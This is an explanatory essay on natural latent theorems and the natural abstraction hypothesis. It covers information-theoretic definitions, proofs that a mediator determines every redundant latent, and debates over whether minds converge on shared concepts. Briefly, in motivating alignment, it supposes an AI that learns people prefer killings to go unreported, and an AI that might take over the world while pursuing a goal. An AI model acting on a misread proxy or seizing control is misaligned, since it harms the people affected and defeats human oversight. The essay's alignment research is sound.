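# What Natural Latent Theorems Prove and What the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Claims

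## Latent variables, information and the problem of shared concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide range of minds, including humans and trained neural networks, learn approximately the same high-level concepts because of the structure of the world. It comes from research on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want. The mathematics of natural latents bears on this hypothesis. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved that under certain conditions a hidden variable in one agent's model of the world must be a function of the hidden variables in another agent's model. Their theorems are narrower than the hypothesis, and getting from the theorems to the hypothesis takes further assumptions.

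The question behind both the natural latent theorems and the natural abstraction hypothesis is whether two agents who predict the same data equally well must share concepts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an essay on the same mathematics, gives a toy example. Alice thinks of a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large, messy neural network. Their odds roughly agree whenever they try to set up a bet, so their bets don't reveal this difference.

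Two people's predictions can match exactly even when their models contain different latent variables. Suppose Alice believes that a coin has a fixed bias, meaning a fixed probability of landing heads, and initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. Bob has no concept of bias. For each flip, he imagines drawing a ball at random from an urn that starts with one white ball and one black. White means heads, and after each draw the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. Both give the first flip a probability of 1/2 for heads. After one head, Alice leans towards biases that favour heads and raises her probability to 2/3. Bob's urn now holds two white balls and one black, so his probability is also 2/3. Both models give any particular sequence of m flips with k heads the probability k!(m−k)!/(m+1)!, so no number of flips could favour one model over the other. Yet Alice's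 model contains a quantity that stays fixed, while Bob's contains a stock of balls that changes with every flip.

### Quine's problem

Wentworth and Lorell trace this difficulty to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975), Quine considered whether every scientific theory has a rival that contradicts it but has the same observable consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this contrastive underdetermination, where the evidence that confirms one theory may confirm others just as well. Sometimes more evidence would settle the matter, but it can't for Alice and Bob, because their models make the same predictions about every possible sequence of flips.

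Quine pointed out that swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory of physics produces a theory that contradicts the original, though an ordinary person would say that the two differ only in terminology. He left open whether a theory still has real rivals once all such rewordings are set aside. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, proved that real rivals remain for every theory that is consistent, has axioms that a mechanical procedure can list, and postulates infinitely many theoretical entities.

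Alice and Bob can also express the same concept differently. If Alice's model contains the coin's probability of heads and Bob's contains its percentage of tails, nobody would say that they have different concepts, because each can compute the other's number. Translatability therefore means that Alice's hidden variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's.

Translatability is weaker than sameness of meaning, as another of Quine's arguments shows. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and writes down "rabbit". A second linguist writes down "undetached rabbit part". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, all the speaker's behaviour fits both translations, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. Quine concluded that there is no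 fact about which translation is right, not merely that the fact is hard to discover. A theorem about functions between variables does not settle that dispute, because the variables "a rabbit is here" and "an undetached rabbit part is here" always take the same value, so each is trivially a function of the other. Translatability guarantees that two agents carry the same information, but not that their words refer to the same thing.

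### Why alignment researchers care

People mostly care about things they infer rather than sense directly. They care about friends, trees and the happiness of strangers, and the light that reaches their eyes matters only as evidence of these things. Wentworth argued in an earlier essay, *The Pointers Problem*, that human values are therefore functions of variables in human models of the world, and that those variables may not correspond to anything in an AI's model. He imagined an AI that asks a person to rank possible worlds from pictures. The person ranks a world low when its pictures include news photographs of mass graves, but doesn't notice the killings in worlds without such pictures. The AI may then learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

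To avoid that error, the AI needs an internal variable that tracks the killings themselves, and its designers need a way to find it. If an AI's concepts match ours, we can state what we want in terms the AI already represents. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes one such plan, which is to find the parts of an AI that work like a utility function and replace them with the user's values, written in abstractions the AI already has. The values can't be written this way if the AI has no matching abstractions.

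### Observables, latents and generative models

Most of the mathematics needs only a small example. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times.

An observable is a variable in the world that both agents make predictions about. Here X1 is the record of the first batch of flips and X2 is the record of the second. A latent, written Λ, is a variable in an agent's model that the agent does not observe directly and that helps explain the observables. Alice's latent is the bias.

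A generative model is a probability distribution over observables and latents together. One can read it as a recipe for producing data. In Alice's recipe, nature first picks a bias and then uses it to produce each batch:

P[X1, X2, Λ] = P[Λ] · P[X1|Λ] · P[X2|Λ]

The upright bar means "given". Averaging over all the values that Λ might have leaves P[X1, X2], which is what Alice expects to see. Agreement on observables is the assumption that this last distribution is the same for both agents. If M^A stands for Alice's model and M^B for Bob's, then for every possible pair of records

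P[X1, X2 | M^A] = P[X1, X2 | M^B]

The assumption covers only the two batches, so Alice and Bob can disagree about anything else, such as the weather, and Wentworth and Lorell's results still apply to the batches. But the two agents must divide the data in the same way, because an agent who saw the 2,000 flips as a single record would have no X1 and X2 to reason about.

### Measuring information in bits

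The theorems use information theory to describe how much one variable reveals about another. All logarithms here are base 2, so information is measured in bits.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, as the average surprise at learning its value:

H(X) = Σ P[x] · log(1/P[x])

The sum runs over the possible values x. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable whose value is certain has an entropy of 0. Let F1 be the first flip of the first batch and F2 the first flip of the second. Before she sees anything, Alice assigns each an entropy of 1 bit.

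Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X:

H(Y|X) = Σ P[x] · H(Y|X=x)

If Alice sees only that F1 was heads, she gives F2 a probability of 2/3 for heads, and her uncertainty about it drops only from 1 bit to 0.918 bits. When the conditional entropy H(Y|X) is zero, knowing X removes all uncertainty about Y, so Y is a function of X. Translatability can therefore be stated in terms of conditional entropy, since Alice's latent is a function of Bob's exactly when H(Λ^A|Λ^B) = 0.

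Whole batches are far more informative than single flips. Wentworth and Lorell calculated that once the second batch is known, 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the median of the first, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. With 1,000 flips, one can estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only when the bias is that close to 1/2. About 6% of the biases that Alice considers possible fall in this range, and for them the uncertainty about the median is roughly 1 bit.

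No finite batch determines the exact bias, however, because it is a real number with endless decimal places. After the first batch, the contents of Bob's urn record how many heads and tails there were. From these he can nearly always work out which side Alice's coin favours, but he cannot recover the coin's bias to the tenth decimal place. How much of Alice's concept Bob shares and can translate therefore depends on how precisely it specifies the bias.

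Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information is symmetric, so X gives as much information about Y as Y gives about X. For the two single flips, it is 1 − 0.918 = 0.082 bits. For the two full batches, it is about 3.9 bits, all of it about the bias.

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third when, for someone who already knows the third, neither helps to predict the other:

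P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1|Λ] · P[X2|Λ]

Equivalently, the conditional mutual information, I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X1|Λ) − H(X1|X2,Λ), is zero. If Alice knew the bias, the first batch would give her no further information about the second, and the 3.9 bits would fall to 0. In Bob's model, knowing the contents of the urn at the end of the first batch has the same effect. Wentworth and Lorell assume that every latent they discuss explains the link between the observables in this way, a condition they call mediation. Their other main condition, redundancy, is roughly that either batch alone is enough to recover the latent.

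Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. It is the average extra surprise, in bits, of someone who predicts with Q when the data really follow P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P[x] · log(P[x]/Q[x])

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are the same. Suppose a third person treats F1 and F2 as unrelated fair flips and gives each of the four possible outcomes a probability of 1/4. Alice gives 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails, and 1/6 to each mixed outcome. The divergence from her distribution to the third person's is 0.082 bits, which equals the mutual information between the flips. The two values match because mutual information is the KL divergence from the joint distribution of two variables to the one they would have if they were independent.

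Real data will rarely satisfy any of these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell give each one an approximation error, ε, which measures how far the condition is from holding, in bits of KL divergence. For conditional independence, they compare the true distribution with the one that would hold if X1 and X2 were independent given Λ, and the divergence equals I(X1;X2|Λ). They express the condition that Y is a function of X as a requirement that Y be independent of an exact copy of itself given X. This holds only if X determines Y, and the error is H(Y|X). Both errors are in the same unit, so Wentworth and Lorell can add them in a proof.

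### Theorems, premises and findings

Arguments about natural abstraction mix three sorts of claim, and each needs a different kind of support. One sort is a theorem, which needs a proof and which no experiment on brains or neural networks could overturn. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent meets their conditions, it is a function of any latent Bob could use to explain the link between the same two observables.

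However, an experiment could show that the theorem does not apply. Its conditions include agreement on observables and a shared division of the data, and the proof does not establish whether a given person and a given network meet them. Nor does it establish whether the latent that Alice needs exists for the parts of the world that people care about. These premises about the world or about learners are bridging assumptions, meaning that the argument needs them to get from the theorems to the hypothesis, but the theorems do not prove them.

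Wentworth and Lorell mention several empirical findings about minds and machines. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Neural networks seem to contain a good deal of structure that people can interpret, and engineers have had success merging separate networks into one. Wentworth and Lorell take these findings as ample evidence that concepts converge in practice, and offer their mathematics because the findings don't guarantee that concepts will converge. The findings also don't show that the theorems explain the convergence, since a network that learns from human writing might pick up human concepts from it whether or not they are natural latents.

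Some people who work on the mathematics make the same distinction. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 essay, begins with a human and a robot looking at a tree, and asks whether each of them thinks of the tree as a thing and whether they could talk about it. One participant in the discussion below the essay hopes that some concepts are so useful that nearly all agents will learn them, and calls this an empirical claim that researchers don't yet know how to test.

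## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims

Wentworth gave the natural abstraction hypothesis its standard form in April 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, where he divided it into three claims. Abstractability means that for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Human-compatibility means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence means that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

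If all three claims hold, people will be able to specify exactly the concepts their values are about. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth gave the example of a strawberry on a plate. A designer could define this formally, and an AI pursuing the definition would produce an actual strawberry on an actual plate, not something that only fit the definition's wording. He added that the AI would still be dangerous, since it might take over the world in the process.

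Wentworth considers the hypothesis mainly empirical, since only experiments can establish whether the world abstracts well and whether the summaries match human concepts. He called convergence "a more mathematical claim" because he hoped to prove which minds learn which abstractions in which environments. In 2021, he was not sure what those theorems should be. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), host Daniel Filan asked him which agents the hypothesis covers, and Wentworth replied that his mathematics did not address that yet.

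Convergence is a claim about what happens inside a mind. One reader of the 2021 essay suggested testing it by checking whether different systems make the same predictions and recommend the same actions. Wentworth said this would not be enough, because systems that behave identically can have very different internal structures, as Alice's and Bob's models of the coin do.

### Information that is relevant far away

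A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and a full description would give the position and velocity of every one. Wentworth pictures a gas as balls bouncing around a sealed box without losing energy. Each collision magnifies any uncertainty about where the balls are heading. He told AXRP that for billiard balls the uncertainty roughly doubles each time. At that rate, an error of one nanometre grows to about a metre after thirty collisions, so measurements made with ordinary instruments would soon be useless for predicting where the balls are. But the collisions don't change the total energy, the number of balls or the volume of the box. These three numbers are all that remains useful for prediction, and they determine the temperature and pressure of the gas.

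"Far away" can mean later in time as well as distant in space. Wentworth defines it by drawing a series of nested boundaries around a system. Each is a Markov blanket, a boundary that every influence between inside and outside must cross. Noise removes information at each crossing, so only information that passes almost perfectly from one boundary to the next reaches distant parts of the world. Once an observer knows a summary of that information, the system's fine details don't help predict distant things. This is the mediation condition, with the summary as the latent.

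Observers in different places may receive different summaries. Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that the abstractions would differ by direction, and said the episode would be a natural abstraction of the region its beam reaches. The hypothesis therefore has to be about minds that deal with much the same parts of the world.

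Which information is relevant also depends on what else exists. Wentworth imagines a single tree surviving the destruction of the Earth. Much of its genetic sequence would not help predict anything far away, so it would not be a natural abstraction. On the real Earth, the same sequence helps predict many similar trees. A description of the DNA that trees share is small compared with all the trees, but still far too long for anyone to hold in mind. People can nevertheless refer to that DNA and learn about it, so a mind can have a concept without storing the whole summary.

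Wentworth's first follow-up to the 2021 essay tested abstractability in a randomly connected network of variables with linear relationships and normally distributed noise. He compared two distant regions of 110 variables and found that the information linking them had about 3 to 10 dimensions. Two of three dimensions stayed the same when he compared a different region. The result supports abstractability for that kind of network, but it is not evidence for human-compatibility because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

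### How strong the claim is

People use "natural" for claims of different strengths, ranging from the claim that many kinds of agent would find an abstraction useful to the claim that some tasks are impossible without it. Wentworth has placed his view between these two, and expects natural abstractions to be the ones that a particular class of systems converges on. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of his research, gives his description of that class as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". A distributed system has many parts working together, like the neurons in a brain. Local selection improves it through small changes, as evolution does with animals and training does with neural networks.

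Wentworth's version claims more than that natural abstractions are useful, because small changes can't reach every useful structure. It doesn't claim that they are necessary, because a powerful enough mind could do without them. Wentworth writes, "Reasoning which is both cheap and correct routes through natural abstractions." A mind could predict a forest without them by simulating every particle in it, but this would take an enormous amount of computing power. Another mind might save effort with an abstraction that doesn't fit the world, but its predictions would be wrong.

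He also concedes that minds can succeed without sharing concepts. A system that encrypted everything it sensed and decrypted its decisions before acting on them would perform perfectly, though its internal workings would look like noise. He expects selection to favour solutions that keep working when the data or the system's own parameters change slightly, and he thinks natural abstractions have this robustness. The convergence claim depends heavily on this expectation, which he offered as a conjecture in 2022.

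How much different minds' concepts must overlap is a separate question. John Maxwell, another commenter on the 2021 essay, distinguished the hypothesis that useful abstractions exist from the hypothesis that there is only one natural way to describe each phenomenon. If there are many useful abstractions, a human and an AI could each have good concepts without sharing them. Alignment is much easier if the second hypothesis is true, but Maxwell took the existence of competing scientific schools as evidence against it.

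Wentworth holds that a mind's values and experience affect which concepts it picks up, but not which concepts are available. An alien who cares about nothing on the Earth's surface probably has no concept of a tree, and people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. He also holds that the available concepts are discrete, so no natural abstraction is almost but not quite the concept of a tree. He compares this to sorting points on a page that form six clumps, in two rows of three. One algorithm may report six groups, another the two rows, and another the three columns. The algorithms may differ slightly over the edges of a clump, but nobody expects a smooth range of answers between two groups and six.

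Discreteness doesn't follow from the hypothesis's other claims. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this with a spinning gear. One mind might track the gear's speed and temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. Slightly different weights give a different sum, so there are infinitely many sums to track. The hypothesis predicts that minds will track speed and temperature and ignore the sums. But anyone who can measure speed and temperature at many places on the gear can also calculate any of the sums at those places. Being easy to recover from different parts of the gear therefore doesn't distinguish speed and temperature from the sums.

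Chan, Lang and Jenner also separate the claim that minds draw on the same set of abstractions from the claim that general-purpose minds can learn the whole set. If the second claim is false, humans and an advanced AI could both use natural abstractions but have few in common. If it is true, people should be able to learn any of the AI's unfamiliar concepts that aren't too large for a human brain, much as the islanders would quickly learn about snow if they saw some.

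### Which concepts it covers

The hypothesis may hold for some subjects and fail for others. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, disagree mainly because Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being right about this. He thought a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable if natural abstraction failed, because no instruction or value could then be translated intact into an AI's concepts.

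Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than Wentworth's guess. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts related to actions, and the largest in concepts that depend on a mind's own workings. He includes human values in this last group, along with "easy to understand", a concept that an AI might lack if it experiences nothing like effort. So even if experiments showed that people and AIs share concepts of trees and electrons, Yudkowsky's main worry would remain.

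Wentworth's framework also does not cover mathematical concepts. He told AXRP that groups and fields, for example, are clearly natural, but that the framework "does not handle that at all". It describes information that survives noise, and mathematical definitions involve no noise. He expected a later version to cover such concepts.

### The everyday evidence

The success of science is the broadest evidence for abstractability. Many things could conceivably affect how fast a sled goes down a hill, including the phase of the moon, yet controlling about a dozen variables is enough to get the same speed each time. In slides on the hypothesis, Wentworth argued that something like this must be true quite often for science to work the way it does. This is a good argument for the sciences that do work, but people notice science most where small summaries exist, and Maxwell pointed to the social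 sciences as an exception. That exception is serious because human values are more like the subject matter of social science than like the motion of a sled.

Word learning provides more striking evidence. Suppose an image is a million bits long, so there are 2^1,000,000 possible images. Every way of dividing them into apples and everything else is a possible meaning of "apple", which gives 2^(2^1,000,000) possible meanings. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining meanings. A learner with no preference among them would therefore need about 2^1,000,000 examples, while Wentworth notes that a baby needs one or two.

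The calculation does not show where babies get the expectations that rule out nearly all of these meanings. They may come from the structure of the world, as Wentworth supposes. Or evolution may have built human brains to notice certain things, and the adults who teach the words have the same kind of brain. In that case babies would learn just as fast, but an AI with a different design might share none of their expectations.

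A child could also learn from earlier words what to expect of later ones. Colunga and Smith (2003), in *The emergence of abstract ideas*, used evidence from babies and neural networks to argue that children's knowledge of how words refer to categories consists of generalisations from words they have already met. If so, a child who quickly learns "apple" is partly drawing on experience of language. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Colunga and Smith's account relies on generalisation by similarity, and a learner that already treats two apples as similar has much of what Wentworth wants to explain.

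Adults can also explain new words to one another with a few examples. This is evidence that humans converge on similar abstractions, but humans share a biology and often a culture. Chan, Lang and Jenner rightly consider such similarities only weak evidence about minds in general.

Neural networks are a better test because they are less like us. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth pointed out that a complete physical model of a forest contains all the information about its trees, but need not have any part that represents trees specifically. Yet researchers have found simple, identifiable representations of trees in some networks that learn only to predict their data. Something besides predictive power must have led these networks to represent trees so simply.

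Filan also mentioned that networks can memorise images of random pixels with random labels, but take longer to do so than to learn real images. Training therefore seems to favour regularities in the data over arbitrary rules, though these may not be the regularities people use.

Researchers have also found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. This is stronger evidence than finding the concept of a tree in a network trained on photographs, because people chose what to photograph, whereas AlphaZero had no human games to copy. But chess is a small domain with exact rules. Researchers who search a network for human concepts may also find them without learning how much of the rest is alien. Studies that compare whole networks have produced mixed results.

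### What would count against it

*Abstractions are not Natural* (Harwood, 2024) argues that minds share abstractions only if they have similar senses, surroundings and goals. In a reply, Wentworth accepted that they need mostly the same environment but denied that they need the same senses. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, he noted, yet found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. He also denied that minds need similar goals or selection pressures. If systems with different goals and pressures failed to converge on the same abstractions, he wrote, that would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis.

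However, he added the conditions that the pressures must reward fairly general abilities and that the systems must actually acquire them. Harwood complained that defenders of the hypothesis readily agree that many systems don't share abstractions, but don't treat this as evidence against it. The complaint has some force, because if two systems use different concepts, a defender can always say that one of them was too narrow or too weak. A fair test would have to fix the standard of general ability before looking at the systems' concepts.

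Discreteness is easier to test, because Wentworth expects it to hold for weaker systems too. Such systems may use only some of the natural abstractions, but they should not use a continuous range of abstractions. If researchers trained many networks on data about gears and found them tracking every possible mixture of speed and temperature, that would count against the hypothesis even if none of the networks was very capable.

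The hypothesis allows for some words that match no natural abstraction, but human-compatibility would be false if there were enough of them. Wentworth has not said how many that would take. He told AXRP that people who use such a word keep confusing one another, because no two of them have quite the same concept. He doesn't think old disputes over whether a whale is a fish are an example. Whales lie at the edge of two clusters, closer to fish in body shape and to mammals in metabolism and genes.

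The last test Wentworth planned in 2021 would use an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and write them in a standard form. He would apply it to the real world and see whether people recognised the results. To build one, researchers need a definition of a natural abstraction exact enough for a computer to use, and Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for a natural latent are an attempt at one.

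## What the theorems prove about shared latents

Suppose a machine prints tickets in pairs. Each pair is either red or blue, with equal probability, and each ticket has its own random serial number. X1 is everything on the first ticket, and X2 is everything on the second. Alice's model has one latent, the colour of the pair. Bob believes that the machine holds four ink cartridges, two red and two blue, and picks one at random for each pair, so his latent is the cartridge number. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the tickets, and Alice's latent is a function of Bob's because each cartridge holds only one colour. Wentworth and Lorell's result implies that the colour would be a function of any latent Bob used to explain the link between the tickets.

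### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between X1 and X2 if X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. The colour mediates, since someone who knows that a pair is red learns nothing more about the second ticket by looking at the first. The cartridge number also mediates, as does the cartridge number together with today's weather. A mediator must contain everything that the two tickets share, but it can also contain irrelevant information.

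A latent Λ' is redundant if each observable alone is enough to recover it. This means that there are functions f1 and f2 such that, with probability 1,

Λ' = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

The colour is redundant because either ticket reveals it, but the cartridge number is not, because a red ticket could have come from either of the red cartridges. Wentworth and Lorell call a redundant latent a "redund". A redund can leave out information that the tickets share, but it can't contain anything that only one of them reveals. Even a constant is redundant, since its value is known without seeing a ticket.

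Under the deterministic definition, a natural latent satisfies both conditions, as the colour does. A weaker, stochastic definition allows the latent's value to stay uncertain even after someone has seen both observables.

The mediation error is I(X1;X2|Λ), the number of bits the observables still share given Λ. The redundancy errors are H(Λ'|X1) and H(Λ'|X2), the uncertainty about Λ' that remains after seeing one observable. All three errors are zero in the exact case.

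The conditions are stricter than they may look. In the example of the coin of unknown bias and its two batches of 1,000 flips, the total number of heads across both batches is the best summary of the evidence about the bias, yet it fails both conditions badly. Someone who has seen only the first batch still has about 6 bits of uncertainty about the total. Someone who knows the total can subtract the heads in the first batch to get the exact number in the second, so the batches still share about 5 bits. The last digits of the total contain information about individual flips, which a natural latent has to leave out. In their first essay on natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell describe the same problem with die rolls and warn that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from it.

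### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem is that if Λ mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ' is redundant over them, then Λ' is a function of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as a pipe between the two observables. Any information present at both ends must have gone through the pipe, so someone who can see inside the pipe can find it.

In the exact case, the proof is short. Given any value λ of the mediator Λ, X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. They are also always equal. Let p be the probability, given λ, that f1(X1) has some particular value v. The probability that both functions have the value v is p because they are equal, and p² because they are independent and each has the value v with probability p. So p = p², which means that p is either 0 or 1, and one value must have probability 1. Λ' is therefore constant given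 Λ, so anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ'.

The approximate case needs an inequality instead:

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2)

On the left is the uncertainty about the redundant latent for someone who knows the mediator. On the right are the mediation error and the two redundancy errors. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a commentary on Wentworth and Lorell's paper, replaces their diagrams with a short entropy proof of this kind. The first step splits the uncertainty about Λ' into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain:

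H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1,Λ)

Next, consider the part that X1 would remove. X1 shares at least as much information with Λ' and X2 together as it does with Λ' alone:

I(Λ';X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ',X2;X1|Λ)

The chain rule for mutual information divides the right-hand side into what X1 shares with X2 and what it shares with Λ' once X2 is also given:

I(Λ',X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|X2,Λ)

X1 can't remove more uncertainty about Λ' than there is, so the last term is no larger than H(Λ'|X2,Λ). Putting these steps together gives

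H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1,Λ) + H(Λ'|X2,Λ)

Extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average, so H(Λ'|X1,Λ) ≤ H(Λ'|X1) and H(Λ'|X2,Λ) ≤ H(Λ'|X2). Substituting these gives the inequality.

Information theorists already knew this inequality. Matveev and Romashchenko (2025), in *Structural Properties of Entropic Vectors and Stability of the Ingleton Inequality*, list it among the standard tools for a different problem and give an even shorter proof. Before the final substitution, the right-hand side exceeds the left by exactly I(X1;X2|Λ',Λ) + H(Λ'|X1,X2,Λ), neither of which can be negative. A computer can also check inequalities of this type by turning them into linear programming problems, as *Spectral Conditions for the Ingleton Inequality* (2026) explains. There is therefore no good reason to doubt the theorem itself. Wentworth and Lorell's new contribution is to use it to compare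 the latents of two agents.

Their own proof uses Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how a joint distribution breaks into factors. Mediation is the diagram X1 ← Λ → X2. Their main tool, the Dangly Bit Lemma, applies when X1 determines Λ' to within ε bits. One can then hang a copy of Λ' from X1 in any diagram, and the diagram's error grows by at most ε. The added error is whatever the rest of the diagram could reveal about Λ' beyond what X1 reveals, and this can't exceed H(Λ'|X1). A 2024 essay, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, applies the lemma twice, once to each observable:

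Λ' ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ'

Removing X1 and X2 can't increase the error, and it leaves Λ' ← Λ → Λ', the diagram for Λ determining Λ'. Wentworth and Lorell write ε_med for the mediation error and bound each redundancy error by ε_red, so their bound is ε_med + 2ε_red.

A bound on the conditional entropy H(Λ'|Λ) also limits how often a translation from Λ to Λ' fails. Suppose Λ' is discrete and someone who knows Λ guesses the most likely value of Λ'. The probability that the guess is wrong is at most half of H(Λ'|Λ), measured in bits, so a bound of 0.1 bits guarantees that the guess is right at least 95% of the time.

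### The median of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to the coin example. The mediator Λ is the coin's bias, and every bias is equally likely at first. The latent Λ' is the median of the first batch, heads or tails. It is approximately redundant because a coin that mostly lands heads in one batch will nearly always do so in the other.

Two of the three errors are zero. The flips are independent given the bias, so I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0. The first batch determines its own median, so H(Λ'|X1) = 0. The remaining error is H(Λ'|X2), the uncertainty about the first batch's median given only the second batch.

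Each number of heads from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely in the second batch. If that batch has b heads, the probability of a heads in the first is

P[a|b] = (1001/2001) · C(1000,a) · C(1000,b) / C(2000,a+b)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding this up over every a below 500 gives the probability that tails came up more often in the first batch. If the second batch has 600 heads, that probability is only a few in a million. If the second batch has 510 heads, it is about 32%, and the median is still uncertain by about 0.9 bits. The script that Wentworth and Lorell published runs through all 1,001 × 1,001 pairs, counts a tie as heads, and produces the average of 0.058 bits mentioned earlier.

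The inequality then limits H(Λ'|Λ) to 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell state a looser bound of about 0.12 bits because their formula counts the larger redundancy error twice, and they leave the tighter one as an exercise. Repeating the calculation with the exact bias in place of the second batch gives the actual value, about 0.041 bits. Someone who knows the bias and guesses that the favoured side came up more often is wrong about 1.3% of the time, well below the 6% that the looser bound allows.

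The theorem applies here even though neither the median nor the exact bias is a natural latent. The median doesn't mediate between the batches, because they share 3.9 bits and the median accounts for only about one. The exact bias isn't redundant, because no finite batch determines it. The theorem needs only one mediator and one redundant latent, and these can be different variables in different people's models. For example, Bob's urn mediates between the batches and determines Alice's median exactly, even though his model has no fixed bias.

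### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent

A natural latent Λ satisfies both conditions: it is a mediator and it is redundant. Because Λ is redundant, the theorem makes it a function of every other mediator. Λ is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains all of its information. Because Λ is also a mediator, every other redundant latent is a function of Λ, which makes Λ the largest redundant latent.

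Wentworth and Lorell usually illustrate natural latents with two separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium. They treat the pressure and temperature together as an approximate natural latent, because either chunk gives a precise estimate of both, and the detailed states of the chunks are nearly independent given those two numbers. The complete history of all the gas between the chunks is also a mediator, but it contains far more information than the pressure and temperature, which it determines. Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is a redundant latent that contains very little information, and the temperature determines it.

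If Λ and Λ' are both natural latents over the same observables, the theorem applies in each direction, so each is a function of the other. One person's latent might take the values "red" and "blue" and another's 0 and 1, but each value of one corresponds to exactly one value of the other. In the approximate case, each latent has low entropy given the other. This uniqueness is relative to the observables, and a different pair may have a different natural latent or none.

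"Smallest" here means being a function of every other mediator. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* proves that this definition agrees with having the least entropy whenever a smallest mediator exists. Let Y be a mediator that is a function of every other mediator to within ε bits, and let Z be the mediator with the least entropy. Then H(Y|Z) ≤ ε. Since H(Z|Y) = H(Z) − H(Y) + H(Y|Z) and H(Z) ≤ H(Y), H(Z|Y) is also at most ε, so Y and Z carry nearly the same information.

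The argument is simpler for redundant latents. If Z has the most entropy of any exactly redundant latent and Y is another, then the pair (Y, Z) is redundant too. The pair can't have more entropy than Z, so Z must determine Y. These results matter in practice because a computer can more easily search for the variable with the most or least entropy than compare a candidate with every possible alternative.

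Two more of the inequalities that Matveev and Romashchenko list show how large a natural latent has to be:

I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ H(Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2) + H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2)

If the errors are zero, the entropy of a natural latent equals the mutual information between the observables. The two tickets have 1 bit of mutual information, which matches the colour's entropy of 1 bit. The cartridge number has an entropy of 2 bits, so it can't be a natural latent with zero errors. For the two batches of flips, a natural latent with small errors would need an entropy close to 3.9 bits.

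### When Alice can guarantee a translation

Wentworth and Lorell's second theorem assumes Alice knows only that Bob agrees with her on the observables and that his latent, like hers, mediates between X1 and X2. Her latent is then guaranteed to be a function of his, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" direction follows from the central theorem. Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates, so his determines hers. In the approximate case,

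H(Λ^A|Λ^B) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ^B) + H(Λ^A|X1) + H(Λ^A|X2)

This bound uses the mediation error of Bob's latent and the redundancy errors of Alice's. This direction holds whether or not Alice's latent mediates, which is why Bob could read the median from his urn.

For the "only if" direction, suppose that Alice has the guarantee. Bob might use X1 itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, because someone who already knows X1 can learn nothing more about it from X2, so I(X1;X2|X1) = 0. By the guarantee, Alice's latent must then be a function of X1. The same argument applies if Bob uses X2, so her latent must also be a function of X2. Her latent therefore satisfies the redundancy condition, and since it mediates by assumption, it is natural. If the guarantee holds only to within ε bits, the same argument gives H(Λ^A|X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ^A|X2) ≤ ε.

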